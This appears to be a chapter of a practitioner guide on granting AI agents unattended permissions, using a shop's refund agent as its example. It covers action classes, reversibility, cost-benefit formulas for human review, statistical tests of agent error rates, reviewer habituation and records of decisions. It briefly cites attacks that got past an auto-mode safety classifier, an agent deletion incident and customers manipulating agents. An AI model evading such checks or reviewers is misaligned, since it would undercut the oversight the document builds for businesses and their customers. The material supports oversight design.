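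Each permission should therefore cover one action class, a group of actions alike in what they change and how hard they are to undo. The shop's agent takes at least five kinds of action: reading orders, emailing customers, cancelling orders, paying small refunds, and paying large refunds. If one permission covered all five, the manager would have to apply a single standard that was either too strict for reading orders or too loose for paying large refunds.

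Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT company Wipro, suggests in the Financial Express that companies assess each action by how serious a mistake would be and how easily someone could reverse the action. A person should authorize actions that are serious and hard to reverse. Serious actions that are easy to reverse may run within limits, provided the company can detect and undo mistakes. Minor actions that are hard to reverse need narrow permissions and a check beforehand. Minor actions that are easy to reverse are the best candidates for running unattended.

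*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers three further properties: how much time there is for review, whether something independent of the agent can verify the result, and whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads. The last applies to refunds because customers write the complaints the agent reads, and a few customers want money the shop doesn't owe them.

An action's risk also depends on its setting. Deleting a file from a scratch folder is a different risk from deleting it from a live system, even with the same tool. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for undoing an action completely. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without outside help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A refund meets only the first condition. The shop knows what it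 paid, but it needs the customer or a bank to return the money, and the customer has already seen the refund.

People don't always agree on how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how reversible their actions are. Sufi later rated a sample of 148 tools with an AI system's help. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original class, and 67 put the tool in a class that was harder to undo. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. For *DelegationBench* (2026), people judged whether an assistant should act or do something else, such as ask first. Their agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A team should therefore write down where each class begins and ends, so that an action's class doesn't depend on who rates it.

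### The Agent Reliability Profile

The most detailed scheme for describing such limits comes from banking. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document in which a company claims that one deployed agent works reliably within stated limits. Hsu used to be the acting head of a US bank regulator. The limits have four parts, which the paper calls axes:

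- **Autonomy tier:** how much the agent does without a person, and who takes over when it can't continue.
- **Operating domain:** the job, data, customers and jurisdiction the claim covers.
- **Actions:** what the agent may do and what it may not.
- **Controls:** approval steps, restricted credentials, payment caps, ways to reverse changes and other safeguards.

There are five tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it can't continue |
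|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, once asked |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits with no approval at the time | The software, by going into a tested safe state |

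An agent is "unprofiled" if nobody has specified its limits, its permitted actions or what happens when it fails. The company then has to specify what is missing, suspend the agent's work or accept the risk in writing. The shop's agent was unprofiled when the manager looked for drift.

Hsu and colleagues assign the tier partly by what reviewers do. If the logs show people approving by reflex, an agent configured for T2 counts as T3. The shop's large refunds were at T3 by that rule, because reviewers approved most of them within three seconds. Hsu and colleagues add that a T4 agent with well-tested limits may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

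The twelve action classes run roughly from easy to hard to undo:

| Class | Example | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo |
| 2. Analyze | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| 3. Draft for a person | Write an email for someone else to send | Fully |
| 4. Recommend | Suggest how to settle a case | Fully |
| 5. Write to internal records | Add a case note | Yes |
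| 6. Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| 8. Transact within limits | Block a card | Partly |
| 9. Move funds | Send a wire transfer | No |
| 10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it increases other risks |
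| 12. Delegate | Create another agent | It extends what agents can do |

Paying a refund moves funds, so it belongs in class 9. If the shop held each refund overnight and could still cancel it, the refund would be closer to class 8. A team can sometimes change an action's class this way without improving the agent.

The list of prohibited actions matters as much as the list of permitted ones. In one of the paper's examples, an agent helps a bank investigate signs of financial crime. It may read case data, draft a report and recommend an outcome, but may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. Prohibitions also have to cover combinations of actions, because one agent could retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, even if none of them could do all three alone. Armesto and Kolb (2026) make the same point about people in *Toward a Science of Intent*: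 a company may let someone draft payments and approve them, but forbid them to do both for the same payment.

The Profile is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues have not yet shown that two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. It is still a useful checklist for a much smaller business, which could fill in the four parts in a few lines for each action class.

### Capability and allowed autonomy

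In the ExxonMobil framework from July 2026, Zheng and colleagues use two five-level scales, one for what a system can do and one for what the company allows. A team first rates the system's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level the system could have. The team then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, considers a lower one. If even the lowest level is too risky, the team has to redesign the system.

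At level 1 of permitted autonomy, the agent does a single task when a person calls it, and at level 2 it only gives advice. At level 3 it carries out tasks under supervision. At level 4 people set its goals and constraints but don't approve its steps, and at level 5 they only set policies. The drilling-data system has level 4 capability but is allowed only level 3 autonomy, and the system that reads field reports has level 3 capability but is allowed only level 2. Zheng and colleagues don't require this one-level gap, and would let a system work at its highest level if the company understood and managed the risks.

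The Profile has no capability scale, but it shows more clearly than Zheng and colleagues' levels which actions are unattended. At the Profile's T2, a person approves every material action. Zheng and colleagues' level 3 includes both actions that a person approves and unapproved actions that are reversible or have safeguards, so a reader can't tell from the level alone whether anyone approves a particular action.

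Both schemes normally give a system one overall level. The shop needs a level for each action class, for example T4 for looking up orders and T2 for large refunds. It also needs to know how often the agent can be wrong before removing review costs more than it saves, and neither scheme supplies that number.

### When review pays

The answer depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the error rate, or share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong
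- *d*, the catch rate, or share of those errors that a reviewer stops
- *L*, the average loss from an error that nobody stops
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one action

Without review, errors cost an average of *pL* per action. With review, the shop pays *c* for every action and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from the errors that reviewers miss. Review is therefore cheaper when

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*,

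which simplifies to

*pdL* > *c*.

Review is worthwhile when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost. The shop should therefore review the action if its error rate is above the break-even rate of *c* / (*dL*).

Lonkar derives an equivalent rule for checking financial documents. Manufacturers have used similar reasoning for decades. In 1986, the quality-control expert W. E. Deming proposed that a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none, depending on which side of a threshold it fell (Baudin, 2017). This follows if every part is equally likely to be faulty, because inspecting each one is then equally worthwhile.

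For the shop, *c* is $1 and *L* is $80 for a small refund or $600 for a large one. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the break-even rate for small refunds is 1 / (0.8 × 80), or about 1.6%. The table also uses the 13.6% from Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, only to illustrate weak review.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Break-even error rate, small refunds | Break-even error rate, large refunds |
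|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6% | 0.21% |
| 13.6% | 9.2% | 1.2% |

With good reviewers, removing review saves the shop money only if the agent gets at least 98.4% of small refunds and about 99.8% of large ones right. This assumes that good reviewers catch 80% of the agent's mistakes, since the shop hasn't yet measured its own catch rate.

A review may also cost more than the reviewer's pay. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the cost of delaying other work waiting for the same person. If the Monday backlog raised the cost of a review to $1.50, the break-even rate for small refunds would rise to 2.3%. Reviewers can also reject or change correct refunds, and the shop should include the cost of these errors in *c*.

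Using one average error rate for every refund can also mislead. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that answer questions about patients' medical records. Two were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time, but to reach 76% reliability with human help, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and only 29.6% of the second's. The team needs to be able to pick out the cases that are likely to be wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if reviewers have time for only some cases, they should start with those that have the largest expected saving, so each additional review saves less than the one before.

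### Repairing review before dropping it

When reviewers catch few mistakes, removing review looks worthwhile under the formula. If 5% of small refunds are wrong, the mistakes cost $640 a day without review. If reviewers catch 13.6% of them, the shop pays $160 a day for review and loses $553 to the mistakes they miss, a total of $713, so dropping review would save $73 a day.

If reviewers caught 80% of mistakes, however, review and missed mistakes together would cost $288 a day, which is $352 less than having no review. The formula compares only the options someone puts into it, so a manager who compares only bad review with no review will overlook better review.

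Giving reviewers more time is one way to catch more mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the chance of finding a mistake within *V* minutes as 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find one. If that average is one minute, a reviewer who spends 1.6 minutes would catch about 80% of mistakes, while one who spends three seconds would catch about 5%. The exact curve is an assumption, but three seconds is too short to compare a refund with an order record.

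Reviewers also check less if they expect few errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Lijo notes that this is not direct evidence about people. Still, a manager who tells reviewers that the agent is almost always right gives them a reason to check less carefully.

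The shop could also show reviewers the order, the refund policy and any earlier payment beside each request. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers caught many more bad requests when the prompt showed the restriction and the consequence. If none of this works, the shop can replace the reviewers with a better check.

### An automatic check as a third option

Imagine that the shop builds a check that compares each refund with the order and payment records. It costs 5 cents per refund. It holds back 70% of wrong refunds and, by mistake, 5% of correct ones. Somebody then spends $1 on each refund it holds, and always sorts it correctly. If 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong, the daily costs are:

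| Arrangement | 160 small refunds | 40 large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $128 | $240 |
| A person reviews all and catches 80% of errors | $186 | $88 |
| A person reviews all and catches 13.6% of errors | $271 | $247 |
| Automatic check, with a person sorting what it holds | $55 | $76 |
| Automatic check, then a person who catches 80% reviews the rest | $176 | $56 |

The automatic check alone is the cheapest choice for small refunds, but large ones justify adding a person's review. About 0.32% of the refunds that pass the check are still wrong. That is well below the 1.6% error rate at which a person's review becomes worth its cost for small refunds, but above the 0.21% threshold for large ones. A team can apply the formula this way at each stage, using the error rate among the cases that remain.

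The last row assumes that people find the mistakes the check misses as reliably as any others, but those mistakes may be harder to spot. A check that uses a language model may also make the same mistakes as the agent. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models this by sometimes using a single random draw to decide whether agents err. Suppose the agent and a reviewing model are each wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Half of the time, one draw decides whether both are wrong, and otherwise their errors are independent. The reviewer then catches only 45% of the agent's errors, although it is right 90% of the time. Ordinary code that compares amounts is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

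A check can miss some kinds of error entirely. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payments in a US food-assistance program. With software that flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did if people also carried out ordinary reviews. Even software that flagged every error it could detect would miss the other types, so the shop should keep having someone look at some refunds that pass.

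An automatic check is easier to test repeatedly than a group of reviewers. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode's classifier with synthetic examples, and then improved the classifier. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A team that changes its check should therefore rerun the old tests along with the new ones.

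### Where the formula fails

The formula works best for frequent mistakes with modest costs that the company pays, and is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose one small refund in a million sets off a fault costing the shop $500,000 and putting it out of business. This adds only 50 cents to the average loss per refund. A $1 review with an 80% chance of stopping the fault would prevent 40 cents of expected loss, so that risk alone would not justify review. Yet at 160 refunds a day, the shop would have about a 6% chance of going out of business each year. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on the worst losses alongside the target for average reliability. The shop needs both because it would not survive to spread such a loss over later refunds.

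The $80 and $600 are also the shop's own losses. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, most of the harm falls on someone who never agreed to the risk. The people who arrived to collect rental cars after the PocketOS deletion were in the same position. Arun points out that reversing an action does not necessarily repair the harm. The shop could add compensation to *L*, but some harms to other people justify prohibiting an action regardless of the result of the calculation.

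Errors may also come all at once. An average error rate of 1% could mean one or two wrong refunds a day, or 99 perfect days followed by one on which every refund is wrong, at a cost of $12,800. When errors cluster like this, even weak review is worth more than the formula suggests. If a reviewer has a 13.6% chance of catching each mistake, the chance of catching at least one of the first 20 is about 95%, and the shop may need only one to decide to stop the agent. This holds only if the reviewer doesn't miss them all for the same reason.

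Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, for instance if the agent saves a wrong note and later relies on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a similar formula, so that each unreviewed action does more harm when people review fewer actions. The best policy may then be to review only some actions. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, people review about a fifth of them.

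Irreversible actions need different treatment. The formula accounts for irreversibility only as greater harm from an error, so a low enough error rate would always justify letting an agent act unattended. *CASEL* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents, instead lets irreversibility rule out some ways of carrying out an action. The formula also depends on a reliable estimate of *p*, and for an irreversible action, the mistakes that would reveal a bad estimate can't be undone.

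Finally, review stops errors and also shows the team what the agent gets wrong. If the team stops reviewing, it loses that information. The shop could keep reviewing eight randomly chosen small refunds a day for $8. If 1% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they would find one only about every 16 days, but they would notice a sharp rise in errors much sooner.

### Capping size and number

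Capping the size of each action lowers *L* without changing the agent. If the shop let the agent pay refunds unattended only up to $25, and a wrong refund cost $20 on average, the break-even error rate would rise from 1.6% to 6.3%, so the shop could tolerate four times as many mistakes.

The shop also needs to limit how many refunds the agent can issue, which its old $25 rule didn't do. Hsu and colleagues list limits on value, volume and speed among their controls. The shop could allow at most 30 small refunds an hour and 200 a day. With a maximum of $100 each, the agent would pay out no more than $3,000 if someone noticed a fault within the hour. The shop should also allow only one unattended refund per order. Otherwise the agent could split a large refund into several small ones, either through a fault or because a customer had learned the limit.

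Some companies may prefer to limit total risk rather than the number of actions. CASEL can track the total estimated risk from actions that the agent has taken directly. If the next action would push the total over the limit, the system proceeds more cautiously. This addresses many small risks adding up, but it depends on how well the software estimates each one.

A team can also permit a weaker version of an action. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may put a hold on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it may not buy the ticket without approval. A hold is easy to release, and a person sees the choice before anyone has to pay for the ticket. The shop could similarly let the agent prepare large refunds and tell the customer that a decision is coming.

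Caps don't stop a single email from disclosing a customer's address. To prevent that, the shop needs a narrower tool, such as one that sends only approved templates to the email address on the order.

The manager therefore chooses small refunds as the first candidate for a new permission. Each may be up to $100, with a limit of one per order, 30 an hour and 200 a day, and the agent may get at most 1.6% of them wrong. Large refunds, emails and cancellations will still need a person's approval, and the agent may keep reading orders unattended. Nobody at the shop yet knows whether the agent's error rate on small refunds is that low.

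## Testing whether the evidence is enough

The shop's manager will let the agent pay small refunds unattended if it gets no more than 1.6% of them wrong. Checking 50 recent refunds against the order and payment records and finding no mistakes wouldn't prove that it meets this limit, because an agent that gets 3% of refunds wrong would still have about a 22% chance of getting all 50 right. The manager has to work out how many refunds to check and what result would be good enough.

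### What a clean record rules out

If an agent gets a share *p* of its actions wrong, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chance that it gets *n* actions in a row right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of getting 299 actions in a row right is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A team that checks 299 actions and finds no errors can therefore rule out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence. The lower confidence bound on the agent's success rate, which is the lowest rate still compatible with the results at that confidence, is 99%.

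For any other limit, the number of clean cases needed is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1.5625% (the shop's limit for small refunds, before rounding) | 191 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2083% (its limit for large refunds) | 1,437 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The agent proposes 160 small refunds a day, so 191 arrive within two days. It proposes 40 large ones a day, so 1,437 take 36 days. Here, as in many cases, the stricter limit applies to the rarer action, because businesses usually make fewer large payments than small ones.

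*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the formula to a common rule of thumb, that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten clean results can't rule out an error rate as high as 25.9%, because both a flawless agent and one that is wrong a quarter of the time can produce them. The figure is not a forecast for the eleventh action, which will probably be fine.

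An agent that properly passes the test can still make many mistakes. One exactly at the shop's limit would get 2.5 small refunds wrong every day, at a cost of $200. The manager accepted this by setting the limit there.

### Leaving room for mistakes

A test that allows no errors will reject many good agents. An agent that gets 0.5% of small refunds wrong is well within the limit, but it has only a 38% chance of getting 191 in a row right. The shop can avoid this by checking more refunds and allowing a few mistakes. With one error it needs 302 refunds to rule out the same rate, and with two it needs 401. For large refunds, a single error raises the number from 1,437 to 2,276, or 57 days' worth.

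If the shop checks 584 small refunds and allows up to four errors, the agent with a 0.5% error rate passes about 83% of the time. An agent with an error rate at the limit still passes only about 5% of the time. The larger test takes four days instead of two, but the extra time is worthwhile because it makes the shop less likely to reject a good agent.

Jarmak recommends a power analysis before widening an agent's authority. The team decides what rise in failures would make the wider permission unacceptable, then estimates how many observations it would need to detect a rise of that size. A success rate alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Nine successes in ten and 90 in 100 are both 90%, but the lower confidence bounds on the true success rate are 61% and 84%.

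A team can also accept less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, uses 90% confidence. At that level, ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. At 95% confidence, it would take 59 cases with no failures. Lower confidence makes sense for actions that are easy to undo, as long as somebody chooses it before seeing the results.

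### Outcomes, not approvals

Reviewers have approved 1,960 large refunds, more than the 1,437 the shop needs, but these approvals can't replace checked outcomes. If reviewers catch only 5% of mistakes, an agent that gets 3% of large refunds wrong, nearly 15 times the limit, would still have about a 5% chance of getting 1,960 approvals in a row.

Good reviewers distort the count in a different way, because they stop mistakes before the refunds go out. Taneja and Weber acknowledge this weakness in their own system, which counts approved runs. They write that a clean run may be evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent, and that they know of no way to correct for this from the approval log alone.

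The shop therefore needs someone to check the agent's original proposals, including those that reviewers changed or rejected, against records that don't depend on the agent or the reviewer. For each kind of action, Jarmak would separately count how often people approved it, how often they changed it first, and how often the outcome was correct. If a reviewer has to fix the target of every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100% even though every query the agent proposed was wrong. Jarmak also mentions a practitioner's proposal to promote agents once reviewers approve roughly 95% of their actions unmodified, and notes that no measurement supports that figure.

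Some outcomes take time to appear. The shop may learn only weeks after a refund that the customer's bank had also returned the money. The two days it takes for 191 small refunds to arrive are therefore the minimum wait, and the count isn't final until late corrections have had time to arrive.

People also have to agree on what counts as a mistake. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions by risk agreed only moderately. Refunds are easier to judge if the shop writes down the rule first. A refund is correct if the order qualifies under the policy, the amount is right, the money goes to the person who paid, and nobody has already refunded the order.

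### Thresholds for a deployment pipeline

Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda propose numerical thresholds for agents that help test and release software in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025). An agent first gives advice, then acts with approval, then acts alone within narrow limits. For example, it may undo a release that has reached at most 20% of traffic. In the final stage it acts alone more generally, with continuous auditing and a way to switch it off.

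For each threshold, the table adds the lower confidence bound for the worst passing result and the result needed to support the stated percentage at 95% confidence.

| Move | Threshold | Worst passing result | True rate it still allows | Result needed to show the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to approved action | 85% over 30 decisions | 26 of 30 | 72% | 29 of 30 |
| Approved action to narrow autonomy | 90% over 50 actions | 45 of 50 | 80% | 49 of 50 |
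| Narrow to general autonomy | 95% over 100 deployments | 95 of 100 | 90% | 99 of 100 |

An agent that fails one deployment in ten could therefore, with some luck, earn the highest level. Each sample is still large enough to support its stated percentage if the agent makes no more than one mistake in it.

The second threshold matters most because it is where the agent first acts unattended. It is also the only one that Baqar and colleagues define by "approval alignment", or how often people agreed with the agent. An agent could meet it just because its reviewers approve everything. The last threshold also requires the agent to break no policies in 100 deployments, but a clean record rules out only a violation rate above about 3%.

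In the paper's own case study, an agent moved from giving advice to taking approved actions after two weeks, and to narrow autonomy after two more. The paper gives the dates of these moves but not the number of decisions each was based on.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after each change, avoids the statistical problem by passing an agent only if the lower bound on its success rate reaches the threshold. This rule is right for testing the agent alone, but many teams want to combine unattended work with some human review, and those teams have to test the combination.

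### READY

Chatrath and colleagues designed READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a five-step method for testing an agent together with the people who review part of its work. They tried it on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital patients' records. One question asks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems gave answers rather than taking actions, but accepting an answer without review raises the same problem as letting an action go ahead without review.

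1. **Define success.** In the main analysis, a system succeeded if its verdict matched the reference answer. A stricter definition also required that it make no disqualifying error in how it reached the verdict.
2. **Choose a review policy on one set of cases.** Each system stated its confidence in every answer. The policy accepted answers above a certain confidence and sent the rest to a person. Using a random half of the cases, 375, the researchers looked for the cutoff that needed the least review while reaching the target.
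3. **Freeze the policy.** Nobody may change the cutoff after this point.
4. **Test it on the held-out cases.** The other 375 played no part in choosing the cutoff.
5. **Qualify it only if the lower bound clears the target.** The target was 76% correct, counting both accepted and reviewed answers, at 95% confidence.

The held-out cases are necessary because a cutoff that looks best on one set of cases does so partly by luck. To allow for this, the researchers aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing the cutoff. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin went on to qualify, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

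At the 76% target, 15 of the 16 systems qualified, but one did so only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 failed because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5%, although its estimated reliability on the held-out cases was 76.2%. It would have needed review on 10.9% of cases, the least of any system, so a team that looked only at the estimate would have picked it.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed review in 147 of 375 cases (39.2%) and Sonnet 5 in 111 (29.6%). Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Across pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half.

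These results depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that 90% of the cases the policies sent to people would end with the right answer. Nobody reviewed those cases, and the lower bound doesn't include any uncertainty about the 90% figure. Chatrath and colleagues report how far it could fall before each system stopped qualifying. Sonnet 5 would still qualify at 67.7% and GPT-5.4 at 80.5%, but GPT-5.6 Luna would need 89.0%, so even slightly weaker reviewers could disqualify it.

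Those margins may be too small in practice. Suppose a system is right on 60% of the cases it sends to people, and the reviewers correct 14% of its mistakes without changing any right answers. Then only about 66% of the reviewed cases would end correctly, and none of the 16 systems would qualify. A company using READY should measure its reviewers' results, which the method allows, instead of assuming them.

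A 76% target would be far too low for refunds, but the shop can follow the same steps. It might use last month's refunds to decide which a person should still see, such as any order with an earlier refund, and then test that rule on next month's refunds. If the rule fails and somebody adjusts it after looking at the mistakes, the adjusted rule needs to be tested on new cases.

### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

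*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time and 35% approved less. The study's analysis of their comments suggests that habit explains the rise better than well-founded trust does.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how many mistakes they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were easy to overlook. They were often highly confident while missing these less visible errors, partly because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed them.

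Planting errors, as the shop plans to do, directly measures how often reviewers catch them. Hsu and colleagues would include this measurement in the evidence for any agent that depends on human approval, along with approval times and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying real near misses as well. People first work out the right answer with plenty of time, and the team then compares it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

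Hsu and colleagues add that such tests need protections for workers and safeguards against using the results as punishment. These also improve the measurement, because a reviewer who fears being disciplined for missing a planted refund may reject anything unusual. That raises the catch rate but delays refunds to customers who are owed money.

At the shop, reviewers catch 7 of the first 50 wrong refunds that the manager plants. After the manager adds the order, the refund policy and any earlier payments to the approval screen, they catch 40 of the next 50. This matches the 80% catch rate used to calculate the 1.6% limit for unattended refunds. With only 50 cases, though, the true rate could be as high as 89%, which would make review worth more and lower the limit to 1.4%.

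The person who checks outcomes can also lose concentration. If they find only 80% of the agent's mistakes, the shop needs 239 refunds with no mistakes found, instead of 191. The shop should therefore plant a few errors in the outcome check too, and exclude them when counting the agent's mistakes.

### Easy, repeated and related cases

The formula assumes that the cases resemble the agent's future work, but even a fair sample can miss a rare kind of case. If one kind of complaint makes up 1% of refunds, there is about a 15% chance that a sample of 191 will include none of them. If the manager already knows of a difficult kind, such as complaints from customers who have been to their bank, the shop should collect extra examples and report them separately.

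Repeated runs of the same case don't count as separate cases. An agent that handles one complaint correctly 100 times has shown that it is consistent on that complaint. For this reason, READY keeps repeated runs of a case together, and does the same with cases that share a patient, customer or account.

Related cases can also make the evidence look much stronger than it is. In a benchmark of attacks on payment agents, a single session produced 47.9% of the outcomes at three of the difficulty levels. *APort Vault* (2026), which reports the benchmark, warns that treating those outcomes as independent would have made its results look far too certain. Suppose 60 of the shop's 191 clean refunds came from one faulty batch of lamps. If the agent was always going to treat those 60 alike, they count as one case, which leaves 132 clean cases. These are enough to rule out only error rates above 2.2%,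 so the agent hasn't passed.

### Stopping at the first good result

A team that keeps testing an agent until it passes will usually get a pass. Taneja and Weber's system requires an unbroken run of clean approvals and starts again from zero after each rejection. They give a formula for how many approvals this takes on average. If the shop adopted such a rule and required 191 correct refunds in a row, an agent that gets 2% wrong, which is over the limit, would still succeed after an average of about 2,320 refunds, or 15 days. The shop would then give it permission because it had ignored all the failed attempts.

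The team should therefore fix the number of cases and the number of allowed errors in advance, and count every case from the start. If the agent fails, the team can improve it and run a new test, but it should keep a record of the failure, because a pass on the third attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

Testing many permissions at once also lets some pass by luck. If a company tests 100 kinds of action at 95% confidence, and the agent is exactly at the limit for all of them, about five will pass. The company can require higher confidence for each one, or accept that a few of its permissions are probably mistakes and watch for them.

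### Changing the agent during the test

If the shop switches to a new model after 100 refunds, it ends up with 100 results for one agent and 91 for another. Neither number is enough, and the two can't be added together because they come from different agents. Jarmak makes the same point about changes to prompts and the surrounding software, and adds that a record built with one reviewer reflects that reviewer as well as the agent. A team should fix the model version before the test, so that the vendor can't replace it midway, and keep the agent's tools and instructions the same throughout.

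Under READY, whether a team can reuse its evidence after a change depends on what changed. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the team can recalculate from the existing results. If the definition of success changes, it can regrade the old cases, provided the records contain everything the new definition requires. If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially, it has to run the test again.

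### Actions too rare to test

Some actions happen too rarely for any of this to work. Suppose the shop gets two refund requests a month for about $2,000 each, and a wrong refund costs it the full amount. With reviewers who catch 80% of mistakes, the break-even error rate is 0.0625%, and ruling out a higher rate takes 4,792 cases without an error. At 24 cases a year, that would take about 200 years. Jarmak concludes that such an action's own record can't justify wider autonomy, even if every outcome so far has been good.

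The evidence must also come from the same kind of action. In Jarmak's example, hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace the credentials a system depends on. Taneja and Weber suggest pooling results within a class of action, for instance across several code repositories. This is reasonable if the action is the same in each place. The shop could pool its $2,000 refunds with other large ones only if the agent handles them in the same way and the same things can go wrong.

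A team can also create test cases. Baqar and colleagues propose replaying at least 100 past incidents to see what the agent would have done, and deliberately causing faults to see how it responds. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, and one bad failure may be enough to refuse permission, but they are less useful for granting it. If the agent handles 100 replays without a failure, the team can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on similar cases is below 3%, but the next incident may be different.

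Making the action less dangerous is often easier than proving that the agent is reliable. If the shop held each $2,000 refund for a day and could still cancel it, a mistake might cost $50 instead, and the shop would need far fewer cases. Jarmak recommends always requiring human approval for actions that can't be made safe this way, however good the record. Taneja and Weber's system does this for 13 of its 33 kinds of action, including deleting a code repository and changing access rights.

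Permanently requiring approval for rare actions costs very little. Reviewing the shop's $2,000 refunds costs $24 a year, and the manager could spend ten times as much on each review and still have no reason to automate the decision.

### The shop runs its test

The manager writes down the plan for small refunds before the test begins. The test will cover the next 584 proposals, with the same model, instructions and tools throughout, and the agent will pass if no more than four are wrong. Reviewers keep approving each refund as usual. A second person, who doesn't see the reviewers' decisions, compares every proposal with the order, the policy and the payment records.

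The refunds arrive within four days, and the manager waits another three weeks to learn of any bank repayments. No single product accounts for more than six of the refunds. The checker finds two wrong proposals, both for customers whose bank had already returned the money. That is an error rate of 0.3%, and the highest rate compatible with the result is about 1.1%. The agent passes, and it would also have passed under the stricter limit of 1.4%.

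The careful check costs $5 per refund, or $2,920 in total. If the error rate stays at 0.3%, ending review of small refunds will save about $125 a day after subtracting the cost of the extra mistakes, so the savings will cover the cost of the check in just over three weeks.

Large refunds are still waiting. The manager set aside eight weeks for them, which will bring in 2,240 refunds. That is enough if all of them are correct, but if one is wrong, 36 more will be needed.

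## Writing the decision down

The agent has passed its test on small refunds, but reviewers still approve every one. The manager could turn off the approval step in a minute, but writes the decision down first.

### What to record

A record for one action class fits on a page.

| Field | What to write | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Action class and limits | What the agent may do, up to what size and how often, and what it may not do | Permission to "pay refunds" would include one for $2,000 |
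| Configuration | Model version, instructions, tools and credentials | The evidence applies only to this configuration |
| Evidence | Cases checked, errors found, and the highest error rate compatible with them | Nobody can check "it did well in testing" later |
| Accepted loss | Expected cost of mistakes, and the most a fault could cost before someone stops it | The person signing should know the price |
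| Remaining checks | What people or software still check, and who is responsible | Otherwise the last check can lapse too |
| Decider | One named person with the authority to accept the loss | Nobody can put a question to "the team" |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why | An objection often points to what will go wrong |
| Start and end dates | When the permission begins and when it lapses | Without an end date, it outlasts its reasons |
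| Conditions for withdrawal | Events that end the permission early | People agree on these more easily before anything has gone wrong |

The Agent Reliability Profile, the banking scheme with four axes, covers most of this. Hsu and colleagues also want each entry to show whether the information was measured, read from the running settings, taken from a document, simply vouched for, or missing. If a policy allows only reading but the agent's credential also allows writing, the Profile has to show the conflict. If PocketOS had kept such a record, "vouched for" beside "test environment only" would have shown that nobody had checked.

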